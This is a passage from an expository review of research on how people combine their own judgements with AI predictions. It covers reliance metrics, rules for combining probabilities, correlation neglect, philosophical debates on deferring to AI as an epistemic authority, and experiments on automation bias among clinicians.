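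This conclusion depends on the appendix, because the upper estimate would produce a large discrimination loss even if nobody could have chosen better. With the clusters, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss and reliance loss was still modest, so the finding holds up. However, the size of the avoidable loss is less certain than it appears in the main chart.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Each defendant's profile listed demographics, the current charge and criminal history, and participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. One group saw the AI's prediction with the profile, while the other answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

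Guo and colleagues found that the best fixed advisor was slightly better in the group that saw the prediction at once, so although the two groups performed equally well, this group made less of what was available. People who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their rate of following the AI closer to the ideal without helping them choose the right cases to follow it on. The evidence is weak, however, because people who saw the prediction at once gave no independent answer, so their reliance rate depends on an estimate of what they would have said. Guo and colleagues also reverse the reliance result in their appendix, where they credit the improvement to the group that saw the prediction at once, even though they say that the appendix supports all their conclusions.

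The framework also put probability answers and yes-or-no answers on the same scale. With the AI's help, people gave better probabilities than they did alone, but their yes-or-no answers were about as good as before. They may have learned something from the AI, but not enough to change a yes to a no.

### How the amount of reliance limits accuracy

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, in which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues extend their 2023 conference paper, gives a simpler account that doesn't require people's first answers or an estimate of what an ideal chooser would know. It considers yes-or-no decisions in which the person sees the AI's recommendation straight away and either adheres to it or overrides it. Adherence is the share of recommendations that match the person's final decision, including those they would have agreed with anyway.

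Someone who adheres to 70% of a 70% accurate AI's recommendations may be right in anything from 40% to 100% of cases, because each wrong recommendation they accept means overriding a right one. For an AI with accuracy $p$, adherence $A$ and many cases, Schoeffer and colleagues' result amounts to

$$|A + p - 1| \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |A - p|.$$

To do better than the AI, a person needs the upper limit on their accuracy to exceed $p$, which requires $A > 2p - 1$. With a 70% accurate AI, they have to adhere to more than 40% of its recommendations, however well they choose which ones to override. With a 90% accurate AI, they have to adhere to more than 80%. High adherence doesn't rule out doing better than the AI unless it reaches 100%, because a person who overrides only one recommendation still does better if that recommendation was wrong.

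Two changes can improve accuracy equally but in opposite ways. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people follow a 70% accurate AI half the time and are right half the time. One explanation lowers adherence to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. With the first explanation, people follow only correct recommendations and override every wrong one, which gives the highest accuracy possible at 30% adherence. With the second, every override is a mistake, and accuracy improves only because people override the AI less often.

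Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance, $Q$, by where a person's accuracy falls between the two limits, from 0 for the worst possible choices to 1 for the best. The nurse ends up with the model's label for 91 patients, the 70 on whom they agreed and the 21 for whom he switched. His limits are 71% and 89%, so his accuracy of 79% gives a $Q$ of 8/18, or 0.44. The rational chooser in Guo and colleagues' framework scored only 83% with the same number of switches. Reaching 89% would require identifying every wrong recommendation, while reaching 83% requires only knowing about paracetamol. This makes 83% a fairer standard for the nurse, although 89% is arithmetically possible.

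Their ideal is stricter still, at 100% accuracy. A person can reach that only when their rate of adherence equals the AI's accuracy, so they define over-reliance as any adherence above that rate. To reach 100%, the nurse would have to correct the 10 errors that he and the model share. A person who can't tell good recommendations from bad should accept all of them, even though this definition would count that as over-reliance.

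Schoeffer and colleagues also applied their framework to three published experiments. In one, the AI was 67.4% accurate, and people saw either static or interactive explanations. Those who saw static explanations adhered to 85.9% of recommendations and were right only 61.5% of the time, with a $Q$ of 0.29. Those who saw interactive explanations adhered to 87.9% and were right only 60.7% of the time, with a $Q$ of 0.22. Both groups overrode more correct recommendations than wrong ones. In the second experiment, the AI was 57.1% accurate. Explanations that highlighted gendered features lowered adherence from 59.6% to 56.5%, closer to the supposed ideal, but accuracy also fell, from 59.5% to 58.0%.

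$Q$ was between 0.50 and 0.53 in the second experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues present $Q$ as comparable between experiments because it doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy, $p$, but the $Q$ expected by chance does. Someone who overrides at random has an expected $Q$ of $1 - p$ whenever their adherence is above $p$, so chance was about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. People did slightly worse than chance in the first experiment and slightly better in the second, so the gap between the experiments is smaller relative to chance than in the raw scores.

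In the third experiment, people classified everyday images. Adherence was again closer to the ideal, and $Q$ and accuracy were lower, when people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. This matches the pattern in Guo and colleagues' main analysis of the re-arrest data and makes it more credible, despite the confusion in their appendix. But the two measures differ, and two experiments on such different tasks can't show how general the pattern is.

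Small experiments can also produce complementarity by luck. With 10 recommendations, 7 of them right, a person who picks 7 at random to adhere to beats the AI if at least 6 of those are correct. The probability is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{6}\binom{3}{1} + \binom{7}{7}\binom{3}{0}}{\binom{10}{7}} = \frac{22}{120} \approx 18.3\%.$$

Even over many cases, a person who overrides an AI at random can end up more accurate than the AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues put the probability at about 31.4% when the AI is 60% accurate and the person follows 95 of its 100 recommendations, because only three of the five overrides need to be right.

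### Changing one loss changes the other

Reliance loss and discrimination loss can be defined separately, but, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, measures that reduce one will probably affect the other. Suppose a supervisor tells the nurse to follow the model in only 60% of disagreements, and he returns to his own label for three of his 21 switches, picked at random. The model was right in 15 of those 21, so on average he loses about 2.1 correct labels and gains 0.9. His accuracy falls from 79% to 77.7%. His reliance loss is now zero, but his discrimination loss has risen from 1.0 to about 1.6. The 60% level is appropriate for someone who knows for which patients to follow the model, so the nurse needs to learn that before he aims for 60%.

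A discrimination loss also doesn't show what the person got wrong. Guo and colleagues note that people may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right on a case, or how likely they are to be right themselves. A nurse who forgets that the model can't account for paracetamol could make the same choices, and get the same score, as a nurse who doubts his own ability to spot a hidden fever.

The framework covers only decisions in which the person adopts either their own prediction or the AI's. In the law-school questions, someone who preferred B could see the AI recommend C, think again and choose D. With numerical predictions, the final answer often lies between the two, so the person has followed neither.

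Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, remove this restriction. Their ideal decision-maker can choose any available action, including one that neither the human nor the AI recommended. To estimate her score, they train a predictor on past cases to estimate the probability of each outcome from the human's decision, the AI's prediction and any other information. They then choose the action with the best expected payoff. They test the predictor on cases it has not seen and check that its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The value of the AI's prediction is how much it raises this score when added to the human's decision. A model can score well on this measure even if the nurse should never adopt its number unchanged.

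## Choosing one prediction versus combining both

Suppose a patient will stay in hospital for 10 days. The nurse predicts 8 and the model predicts 13, so the ward will be off by 2 days if it follows the nurse and by 3 if it follows the model. The average of the two predictions is 10.5, which is off by only half a day. Combining the predictions works better here than selecting either one, because the two errors lie on opposite sides of the true value and partly cancel.

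A plain average beats both predictions only when they lie on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the model had predicted 17, the average would have been 12.5, further from the truth than the nurse's 8. When both predictions lie on the same side, the average can't beat the better one. Predictions of 12 and 13 average 12.5, which is worse than the first and better than the second, but may still suit someone who has no idea which to pick.

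### When a mixture helps

Ferrario works out the condition for numerical predictions over many cases, measuring loss by the square of the error. The team gives the human's prediction a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and the AI's prediction the rest, using the same weight every time. The best weight is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i^{AI} - \hat y_i^{H})(\hat y_i^{AI} - y_i)}{\sum_i (\hat y_i^{AI} - \hat y_i^{H})^2},$$

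where $\hat y_i^H$ and $\hat y_i^{AI}$ are the two predictions for case $i$ and $y_i$ is the truth. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the team should use 0 or 1, which means following one advisor throughout.

For combining to help, the human has to disagree with the AI in the direction that corrects its errors, and by enough. When the truth is 10 and the model predicts 13, a nurse who predicts 15 is even further off, so the ward should ignore his prediction. A nurse who predicts 12 is closer than the model but still too high, so mixing in the model's 13 only makes his prediction worse. A nurse who predicts 8 goes past the truth, and giving his prediction its best weight of 0.6 produces the true value, 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.

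Mixing removes the AI's error only to the extent that the human's disagreement with the AI offsets it. For example, a second patient will stay 6 days, and both the nurse and the model predict 7. The best weight is still 0.6. The mixture correctly predicts 10 days for the first patient, but it predicts 7 for the second because any mixture of 7 and 7 is 7. Its average squared error is 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the nurse and 5 for the model. Choosing the better prediction for each patient in hindsight would also give 2.5, and no method of choosing between the two predictions can do better than that.

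Meeting Ferrario's condition guarantees a lower error than always following the better advisor, but not a lower error than picking the more accurate advisor for each case in hindsight. In the earlier example of two 6-day stays, each advisor was exactly right about one patient and 4 days out for the other. Averaging their predictions halves the mean squared error from 8 to 4, while picking in hindsight would reduce it to 0.

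The formula also uses the true answers, which nobody has when the decision is made. A ward would have to estimate the weight from past patients and hope that the nurse and the model keep making the same kinds of errors as before. Ferrario illustrates the condition with a model trained on California house prices, but he generates the human predictions artificially, controlling the size and direction of their differences from the model's. The illustration therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real people disagree with a model in a useful direction.

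With three advisors, the order of combining matters too. Suppose an expert, an assistant and an AI each make a prediction, and each step is a plain average of two predictions. If the expert and the assistant combine first and the AI joins afterwards, the AI gets half the total weight and each human a quarter. If the assistant and the AI combine first, the expert gets half and the other two a quarter each. A hospital could therefore change how much influence its model has by changing when staff see the prediction. Ferrario proves that using different weights at each step can undo this effect. To keep the AI at a half in the second arrangement, the assistant's prediction needs a weight of one third when combined with the AI's, and the expert's needs one quarter in the final step.

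### Why no average of 60% and 80% beats 80%

Suppose a nurse and a model each estimate the probability that a patient needs urgent care. The nurse gives 60% and the model 80%, so any average of the two lies between those numbers. If the patient does need urgent care, the best prediction would have been 100%, and the model's 80% is closer to that than any average. If the patient doesn't, the best prediction would have been 0%, and the nurse's 60% is closer than any average.

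Combining two predictions of length of stay can cancel some of their error, because the true length can fall between them. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, where the outcome is either 0 or 1. Every probability between those values is too low if the answer is yes and too high if it is no, so both predictions err in the same direction.

Ferrario generalises this into an impossibility result. He assumes that the combined probability never leaves the range of the individual ones, and that moving probability towards the true answer never increases the loss. Most standard losses meet the second assumption, including squared error and cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth). Under these assumptions, one advisor's probability in each case is at least as close to the truth as the combined one. On average, the team therefore can't beat picking the best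 advisor for each case in hindsight, however many advisors it has and in whatever order it combines them.

Under this result, it is still possible to do as well as the best fixed advisor. Suppose two patients both need urgent care. The nurse gives them probabilities of 90% and 50%, and the model gives them 50% and 90%. Each advisor has a mean squared error of 0.13, while averaging their predictions gives 70% for both patients and an error of 0.09. Averaging would therefore help a hospital that can't tell in advance which advisor to follow, although choosing the better prediction for each patient in hindsight would have reduced the error to 0.01.

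To beat hindsight, the combined probability has to leave the range. The rule Ferrario offers works with odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, and averages their logarithms. It then multiplies the result by a factor $\lambda$ of at least 1 before converting it back into a probability:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \lambda\,\big[\alpha \operatorname{logit}(p_H) + (1-\alpha)\operatorname{logit}(p_{AI})\big], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

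The nurse's 60% is odds of 1.5, and the model's 80% is odds of 4. With equal weights and $\lambda = 1$, the rule gives 71%, which is between the two predictions. With $\lambda = 2$, it multiplies the two odds to give 6, or 86%. The reasoning is that when two advisors lean the same way for different reasons, we should be more confident than either of them is.

They may also both be wrong. If the patient is healthy, 86% is worse than either original prediction. In Ferrario's simulations with artificial pairs of predictors, stronger rules often did better than choosing the better prediction in hindsight, but a few confident mistakes could outweigh many small gains because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

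### Two risks of 8% that make 20%

The rule has another weakness when the outcome is rare. Suppose a dangerous infection affects 3% of arriving patients, and a hospital starts treatment when the risk exceeds 10%. For one patient, the nurse estimates 8% after examining her, and the model estimates 8% from her blood test. Each estimate is correct given the information it is based on. Both are below the threshold, so the hospital sends her home whether it selects one estimate or averages the two.

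But both have found a reason for concern. Each has raised the risk from 3% to 8%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.8. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the hospital should apply both increases. Independence here means that among infected patients, the examination gives no clue to the blood test, and the same holds among uninfected patients. The combined odds are then

$$\frac{\text{odds}_H \times \text{odds}_{AI}}{\text{odds}_{\text{base}}} = \frac{0.087 \times 0.087}{0.031} \approx 0.24,$$

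which is a risk of about 20%, twice the threshold. The hospital should treat her, although neither advisor would have recommended it.

Ferrario's rule with $\lambda = 2$ would move the estimate the wrong way, to less than 1%. The rule strengthens the evidence by pushing the estimate away from 50%, so it lowers the 8%. It should push away from the base rate instead, which would raise the estimate, because 8% is high for a condition that affects 3% of patients. The two methods agree only when the base rate is 50%, as in the previous example if half of all patients need urgent care.

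*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a more extreme case. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, which rises to 83.1% with two flags if the evidence is independent. Together, the doctor and the AI can justify a treatment that requires near-certainty, though neither is much use for that alone.

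Measuring reliance only on disagreements would miss the patient whose two predicted risks are both 8%. Even the best informed choice between the predictions would miss this patient, because both options are 8%.

When two yes-or-no labels disagree, however, the hospital has to choose one of them. Combining the predictions can still help it decide which, but only if it has recorded more than the labels, such as probabilities or the evidence behind each label.

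With three or more labels, combining two predictions can produce a correct label that neither advisor ranked first. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a 50% chance of influenza, 45% of dengue and 5% of a cold, while a model gives 5%, 45% and 50%. The nurse's first choice is influenza and the model's is a cold, but the average puts dengue first, at 45% against 27.5% for each of the others. If the patient has dengue, the average is correct and both first choices are wrong. Ferrario's impossibility result, which extends to several labels under cross-entropy, still holds here because the average gives dengue no more than the 45% that each advisor gave it. The gain appears only when the hospital scores the final label rather than the probabilities.

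### Counting the same evidence twice

The 20% figure depends on independence. If the nurse had got his 8% by reading the same blood test as the model, the second estimate would add nothing and the risk would still be 8%. Knowing that both advisors are individually accurate doesn't settle which figure is right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg to this effect. Without information about how the predictions are related, no method of combining calibrated predictions can be sure to improve on them, except under restrictive conditions. (A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 8% of the patients it puts at 8% turn out to be ill.)

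People often ignore such overlaps, a mistake called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models a person who always makes this mistake. In the model, the truth is a number, and there are many small, equally informative clues to it. The person and the AI each see some of the clues and report an average. The person knows the base rate and how precise each report is, but treats the two reports as independent. For example, if a nurse has a patient's pulse and temperature, and an AI has the temperature and a blood test, a nurse who treats their reports as independent will count the temperature twice.

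The model's central quantity is the overlap $\lambda$, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has (a different $\lambda$ from Ferrario's). In the example it is one half, which turns out to be the critical value. Below it, even a weak AI improves the person's predictions, because it brings more new evidence than old. Above it, the AI helps only if

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1),$$

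where $\tau_A$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_0$ are the precisions of the AI's information, the person's information and the base rate. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so higher means more informative. A weaker AI makes the person worse than they were alone, because the harm from counting evidence twice exceeds the value of the new evidence.

When a person and a base rate each have a precision of 1 and the overlap is two thirds, an AI with a precision below about 0.67 makes the person's predictions worse. Between 0.67 and about 1.11, the person with the AI does better than either alone. Above 1.11, the AI does better without the person, who keeps giving their own clues too much weight. If the overlap exceeds three quarters, the person with the AI never does better than both would alone, so it is always best to use whichever of the two is better alone.

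For an ideal combiner, by contrast, more information never makes predictions worse, and the person's clues remain useful unless the AI already has them all. The only reason to remove the person is therefore the double counting of clues they share with the AI. The paper suggests training AI systems to predict what people miss, and training people to recognise what the AI has already used.

These results are theorems about a hypothetical person and have not been tested in an experiment. The paper cites other research in which people neglected correlation, but real people may neglect it only partly, or may make the opposite mistake and ignore a model that has new information. The critical value of one half also depends on the assumption that the person adds the two reports with otherwise perfect weights. The general finding that a model can make users overconfident by mostly repeating what they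 know is more credible than the exact thresholds.

### When human and model err together

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* starts from a decision-maker who would combine her predictions with an AI's correctly if she knew how good the AI was. She often doesn't know this when the model or the kind of question is new. She can easily get the model's predictions and learn how they relate to her own, but the true answers are hard to obtain. She wants a rule that is certain to improve on her own judgement for every level of AI quality she considers possible.

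In the basic version, the truth and both errors follow normal distributions, and loss is squared error. Such a rule exists if the AI's predictions track the truth at least slightly and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. She works out what the AI would be likely to predict given her own prediction, subtracts that from its actual prediction, and adds a small fraction of the difference to her answer. The paper proves similar results for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund an experiment, and for some errors that are not normally distributed.

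If the errors are positively correlated, the rule exists only when

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, and $\delta$ is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the AI's prediction and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in her own predictions, $\phi_H$, that is noise rather than a response to the truth, $\theta$. The less noise her predictions contain, the less shared error she can tolerate, so when errors are correlated, the surest reason for her to use the AI is that her own judgement is poor.

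This is a demanding standard. If she knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, she could benefit from any information in them that she didn't already have. She could even use an AI that was reliably wrong, by adjusting her own prediction in the opposite direction. Someone content with a probable improvement would also use the AI more often than the rule allows.

The paper then measures the correlation between human and model errors in real forecasts, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on 43 survey experiments whose results people and models had tried to predict. Compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, combining the predictions by the cautious rule gave no improvement on ForecastBench, to three decimal places, and reduced squared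 error by about 3% on the survey experiments.

The 0.963 probably exaggerates how much the forecasters had in common. On most ForecastBench questions, forecasters estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so their errors on each question all go in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50%, with small independent variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any evidence. The survey experiments are a better test because forecasters predicted the sizes of effects, which they could overestimate or underestimate.

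The researchers also tried to make the model's errors less like the human ones by changing its instructions, for instance by asking it to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious answer. Only asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments made the correlation between the errors negative, moving it from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own squared error rose by almost a quarter, but the combined forecast improved to 6.5% better than the human forecasts alone. The model became more useful in combination, even though anyone who had to rely on a single source throughout would have had even less reason to choose it.

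### Should a better judge's view replace one's own?

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys a parallel dispute in philosophy about epistemic authorities, people much better placed than we are to know about some subject. Preemptionists hold that when we learn what an authority believes, we should adopt the belief and let it replace all our own reasons on the question. Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Others, including Jennifer Lackey and Jäger himself, treat the authority's view as one piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest.

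The main argument for replacement, the track-record argument, is that if an authority is right more often than we are, then whenever our own reasons lead us away from their answer, we are more likely to be wrong than right. Weighing our reasons against theirs can only change the result by leading us away from their answer, so we will be right most often if we accept their answer without weighing.

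Suppose an authority is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and we are right about 70%, with unrelated errors. We disagree on 34% of questions. The authority is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, and we are right in the other 7. If we weight each answer by its source's record, we will therefore side with the authority whenever we disagree, just as we would if we replaced our own reasons with the authority's answer. Weighing both answers, the "half-measure" that the argument warns against, reduces accuracy only if we overrate ourselves.

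The two approaches do differ in how confident they leave us. After replacement, we are 90% confident every time. But when we agree with the authority, the shared answer is right 95% of the time, and when we disagree, the authority is right only 79% of the time. Someone who has discarded their own view can't tell these cases apart, so they don't know which answers to get a second opinion on. Agreement is central to Jäger's criticism in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), which argues that replacement goes especially wrong when both parties already share a belief or lean the same way. This happens with the patient whose risk the nurse and the model both estimated at 8%, because a nurse who replaces his estimate with the model's stays at 8% and sends her home.

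Preemptionists can limit the damage by narrowing who counts as an authority. Jäger notes that we wouldn't normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority if we are right 78% of the time. In Zagzebski's example, a patient should obviously stop deferring to a trusted doctor who one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, allows laypeople to reject an authority's claim if other authorities dispute it or it contains a logical mistake. *To preempt or not to preempt* takes the middle position that we should neither always add an authority's judgement to our own reasons nor always replace our reasons with it.

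### Deferring to a model

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems. He thinks some systems, such as accurate diagnostic tools, may qualify as artificial epistemic authorities, and he asks whether their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. The track-record argument looks strong here, because a model can have an excellent record and doesn't get tired.

Lange still rejects replacement, and argues that the standard objections to it are more serious for AI. First, a user impressed by a model's record may assume that it has already taken into account everything they know. Second, a model may not show the hesitation or self-contradiction that can warn someone listening to a human expert. Third, a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output has no reasons left to examine. The second objection is weaker for a model that reports probabilities,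 since a probability of 55% signals uncertainty. The first applies to any model with a limited set of inputs, however accurate it is.

He proposes that the output should add to the user's reasons rather than replace them. His practical rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the area in which the model has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the model plausibly did not consider. Lange, in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, adds that an output's weight should be proportional to demonstrated reliability.

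*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can be authorities or have genuine epistemic expertise, and rejects the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on them. These objections concern expert status and duty more than whether using a model's predictions improves accuracy. For example, a nurse who ignores a thermometer will make worse predictions, even though the thermometer has no expertise.

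The two views lead to different decisions in the paracetamol example. Suppose the model puts a patient's risk of infection at 8%, partly because her temperature is normal, and the nurse learns that she took paracetamol an hour ago. Among past patients with charts like hers, recent paracetamol use was twice as common in those who turned out to be infected as in those who did not. This doubles her odds of infection and raises her risk to about 15%, above the 10% threshold for treatment. Under strict replacement, the nurse has to ignore the paracetamol and send her home. If he uses the model's figure as evidence, he combines it with the new fact and treats her.

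A preemptionist could reply that the model is an authority only on patients as their charts describe them, so it loses its authority over this one, much as a formula does over Meehl's professor with the broken leg. That reply avoids the mistake but leaves open what the nurse should believe next. The model's 8% is still his best starting point, and the total-evidence view recommends starting there. Lange's four conditions similarly give the nurse a reason to reconsider but not a new estimate. He needs the past records to know that the answer is 15% and not 9% or 50%.

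Replacement does better when the model has already used the fact. Suppose it puts another patient's risk at 12%, after allowing for her normal temperature. The nurse sees that her temperature is normal, remembers that this halves the odds of infection, and lowers the risk to about 6%. He has counted the temperature twice and sends home a patient he should have treated. If he had adopted the model's figure, he would have treated her. An ideal reasoner would weigh all the evidence in both cases and treat both patients, but would need to know which facts the model had used. A hospital can give its nurses some of that knowledge by listing the model's inputs next to its prediction.

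## Whether people can tell which prediction to follow

To choose well for a particular patient, the nurse needs to know how likely the model is to be right about her and how likely he is to be right himself. He also needs a cue that varies between patients and sometimes changes whether he or the model is more likely to be right, as paracetamol did. Without such a cue, he should always follow whichever is more accurate overall. He may also fail to act on a cue if he overestimates his own accuracy.

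People usually seem to lack at least one of these. That would fit the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams on average failed to beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone. A year earlier, Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons in which people saw an AI's advice with an explanation. In 21 of them, the team failed to beat the better of the two. In three, it succeeded both with and without the explanation. Explanations seemed to make the difference in only the remaining five.

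People with access to a model can perform much worse than the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half of the physicians had access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could have gained about 16 points by submitting the model's answers. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

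### Overrating oneself

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overrate themselves make poor use of an AI. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions about short paragraphs, with advice from an AI. Participants who showed the Dunning-Kruger effect, meaning that they did badly but overestimated how well they did, relied on the AI significantly less than the others. Similarly, a nurse who is right 70% of the time but thinks he is right 90% of the time would rely less on an 80% accurate model than if he knew his own accuracy.

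As a remedy, the researchers also tried a tutorial that showed participants the correct answers to questions they had already attempted and explained why those answers were right and their own were wrong. Participants then judged their own performance more accurately. Those who had overrated themselves seemed to rely on the AI more appropriately, although He and colleagues describe the improvement as limited and not statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse.

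More accurate self-knowledge can lead someone to choose worse when it corrects only one of two mistakes that had cancelled out. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time but thinks it is 60%, while the AI is right 80% of the time but she thinks it is 65%. She follows the AI. If the tutorial then corrects her opinion of herself but not of the AI, she will think she is the better of the two and follow her own answers, and her accuracy will fall from 80% to 70%. Similarly, He and colleagues suggest that learning their real performance gave some people an illusion of superiority over the AI. Feedback on people's own work is therefore safer when it comes with the AI's results on the same questions.

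A person's opinion of their own skill can also become outdated. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that marks possible adenomas, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI in the three months afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the endoscopists did lose skill, those who judge themselves by their old record will overrule the AI too readily.

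Even if the nurse judges his overall skill accurately, that gives him the same estimate for every case. To decide when to overrule the model, he has to be more confident about the patients he gets right than about those he gets wrong, and a tutorial about his average score can't teach him that.

### Judging an AI by its other work

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people judge an AI separately for each kind of task. Their 611 participants played a farmer predicting how much extra water two fictional crops would need, based on three numbers describing the environment. Participants received a simple, fairly accurate rule for one crop but had to work out a rule for the other from limited experience. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. In some groups the AI made the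 best possible predictions for both crops, and in others it made systematic errors for one of them.

Participants took the AI's errors on one crop into account when deciding whether to delegate the other, even though the two tasks were unrelated and the errors were no reason to distrust it there. When the AI was excellent on the easy crop and poor on the hard one, people delegated the easy crop less often than when it was excellent on both. When it was excellent on the hard crop and poor on the easy one, they could become more willing to delegate the hard one.

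A machine that fails at one job may well be unreliable at others, which could explain the first result, but people who reasoned this way would have delegated less in both situations. Erlei and colleagues think the difference depends on how confident people are and whether they have a rule of their own to use. The AI outperformed almost every participant on both crops, even where it made systematic errors, so people who delegated less usually made worse predictions. A nurse could make the same mistake if he stopped trusting the triage model on triage because it predicted length of stay badly.

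Erlei and colleagues found moderate evidence that people delegated the hard crop more readily when random variation caused constant small errors than when it caused rare large ones. They warn that people may be especially likely to abandon a good model in medicine, where rare errors can be very serious.

### When the model's reliability depends on its answer

A model's answer can itself indicate how much to trust it, but people may struggle to use this cue. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues on colds, influenza and dengue fever, participants learned to rely more appropriately on the model trained on balanced data. The model trained on too many dengue cases disrupted this learning.

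An invented example shows why such a model is hard to use. Of 100 patients, 60 have a cold, 30 have influenza and 10 have dengue. A model labels 40 of them as dengue, including all 10 who have it, and labels the other 60 correctly. It is right about 70 of the 100 patients, but only a quarter of its dengue labels are right, while its other labels are always right. Someone who notices the false dengue labels and stops trusting the model altogether will ignore 60 correct labels, while someone who treats every label as 70% likely to be right will believe three false dengue labels for every true one.

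Base rate neglect makes this worse, because a person who forgets how rare dengue is will find the false alarms plausible. Von Felten and colleagues looked for neglect by counting how often participants named each disease. People who allowed for base rates should have named the cold most often and dengue least. The researchers found that the unbalanced model and the participants' own neglect reinforced each other, while balanced data could help to correct the neglect. Their measure is rough, because someone who can't tell the diseases apart and guesses will also name each about a third of the time, and so will appear to neglect base rates.

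Experience on the job may not teach people how reliable a model is either. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, which makes such a pattern hard to notice. The hospital has to count the errors and give clinicians the results, preferably broken down by label.

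### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues found evidence of automation bias in a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

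| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns includes both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. The rate of wrong suggestions, 12 in 40, was far higher than for systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

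Training doesn't remove the danger that people will follow a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

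Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. If the errors lowered scores only in the three of six cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points on average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among physicians who read the advice.

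Every physician in the trial in Pakistan had received the training, so the results can't show whether it reduced the harm. Every physician also had access to advice, so although the flawed recommendations were worse than good ones, the trial can't show whether they were worse than no advice.

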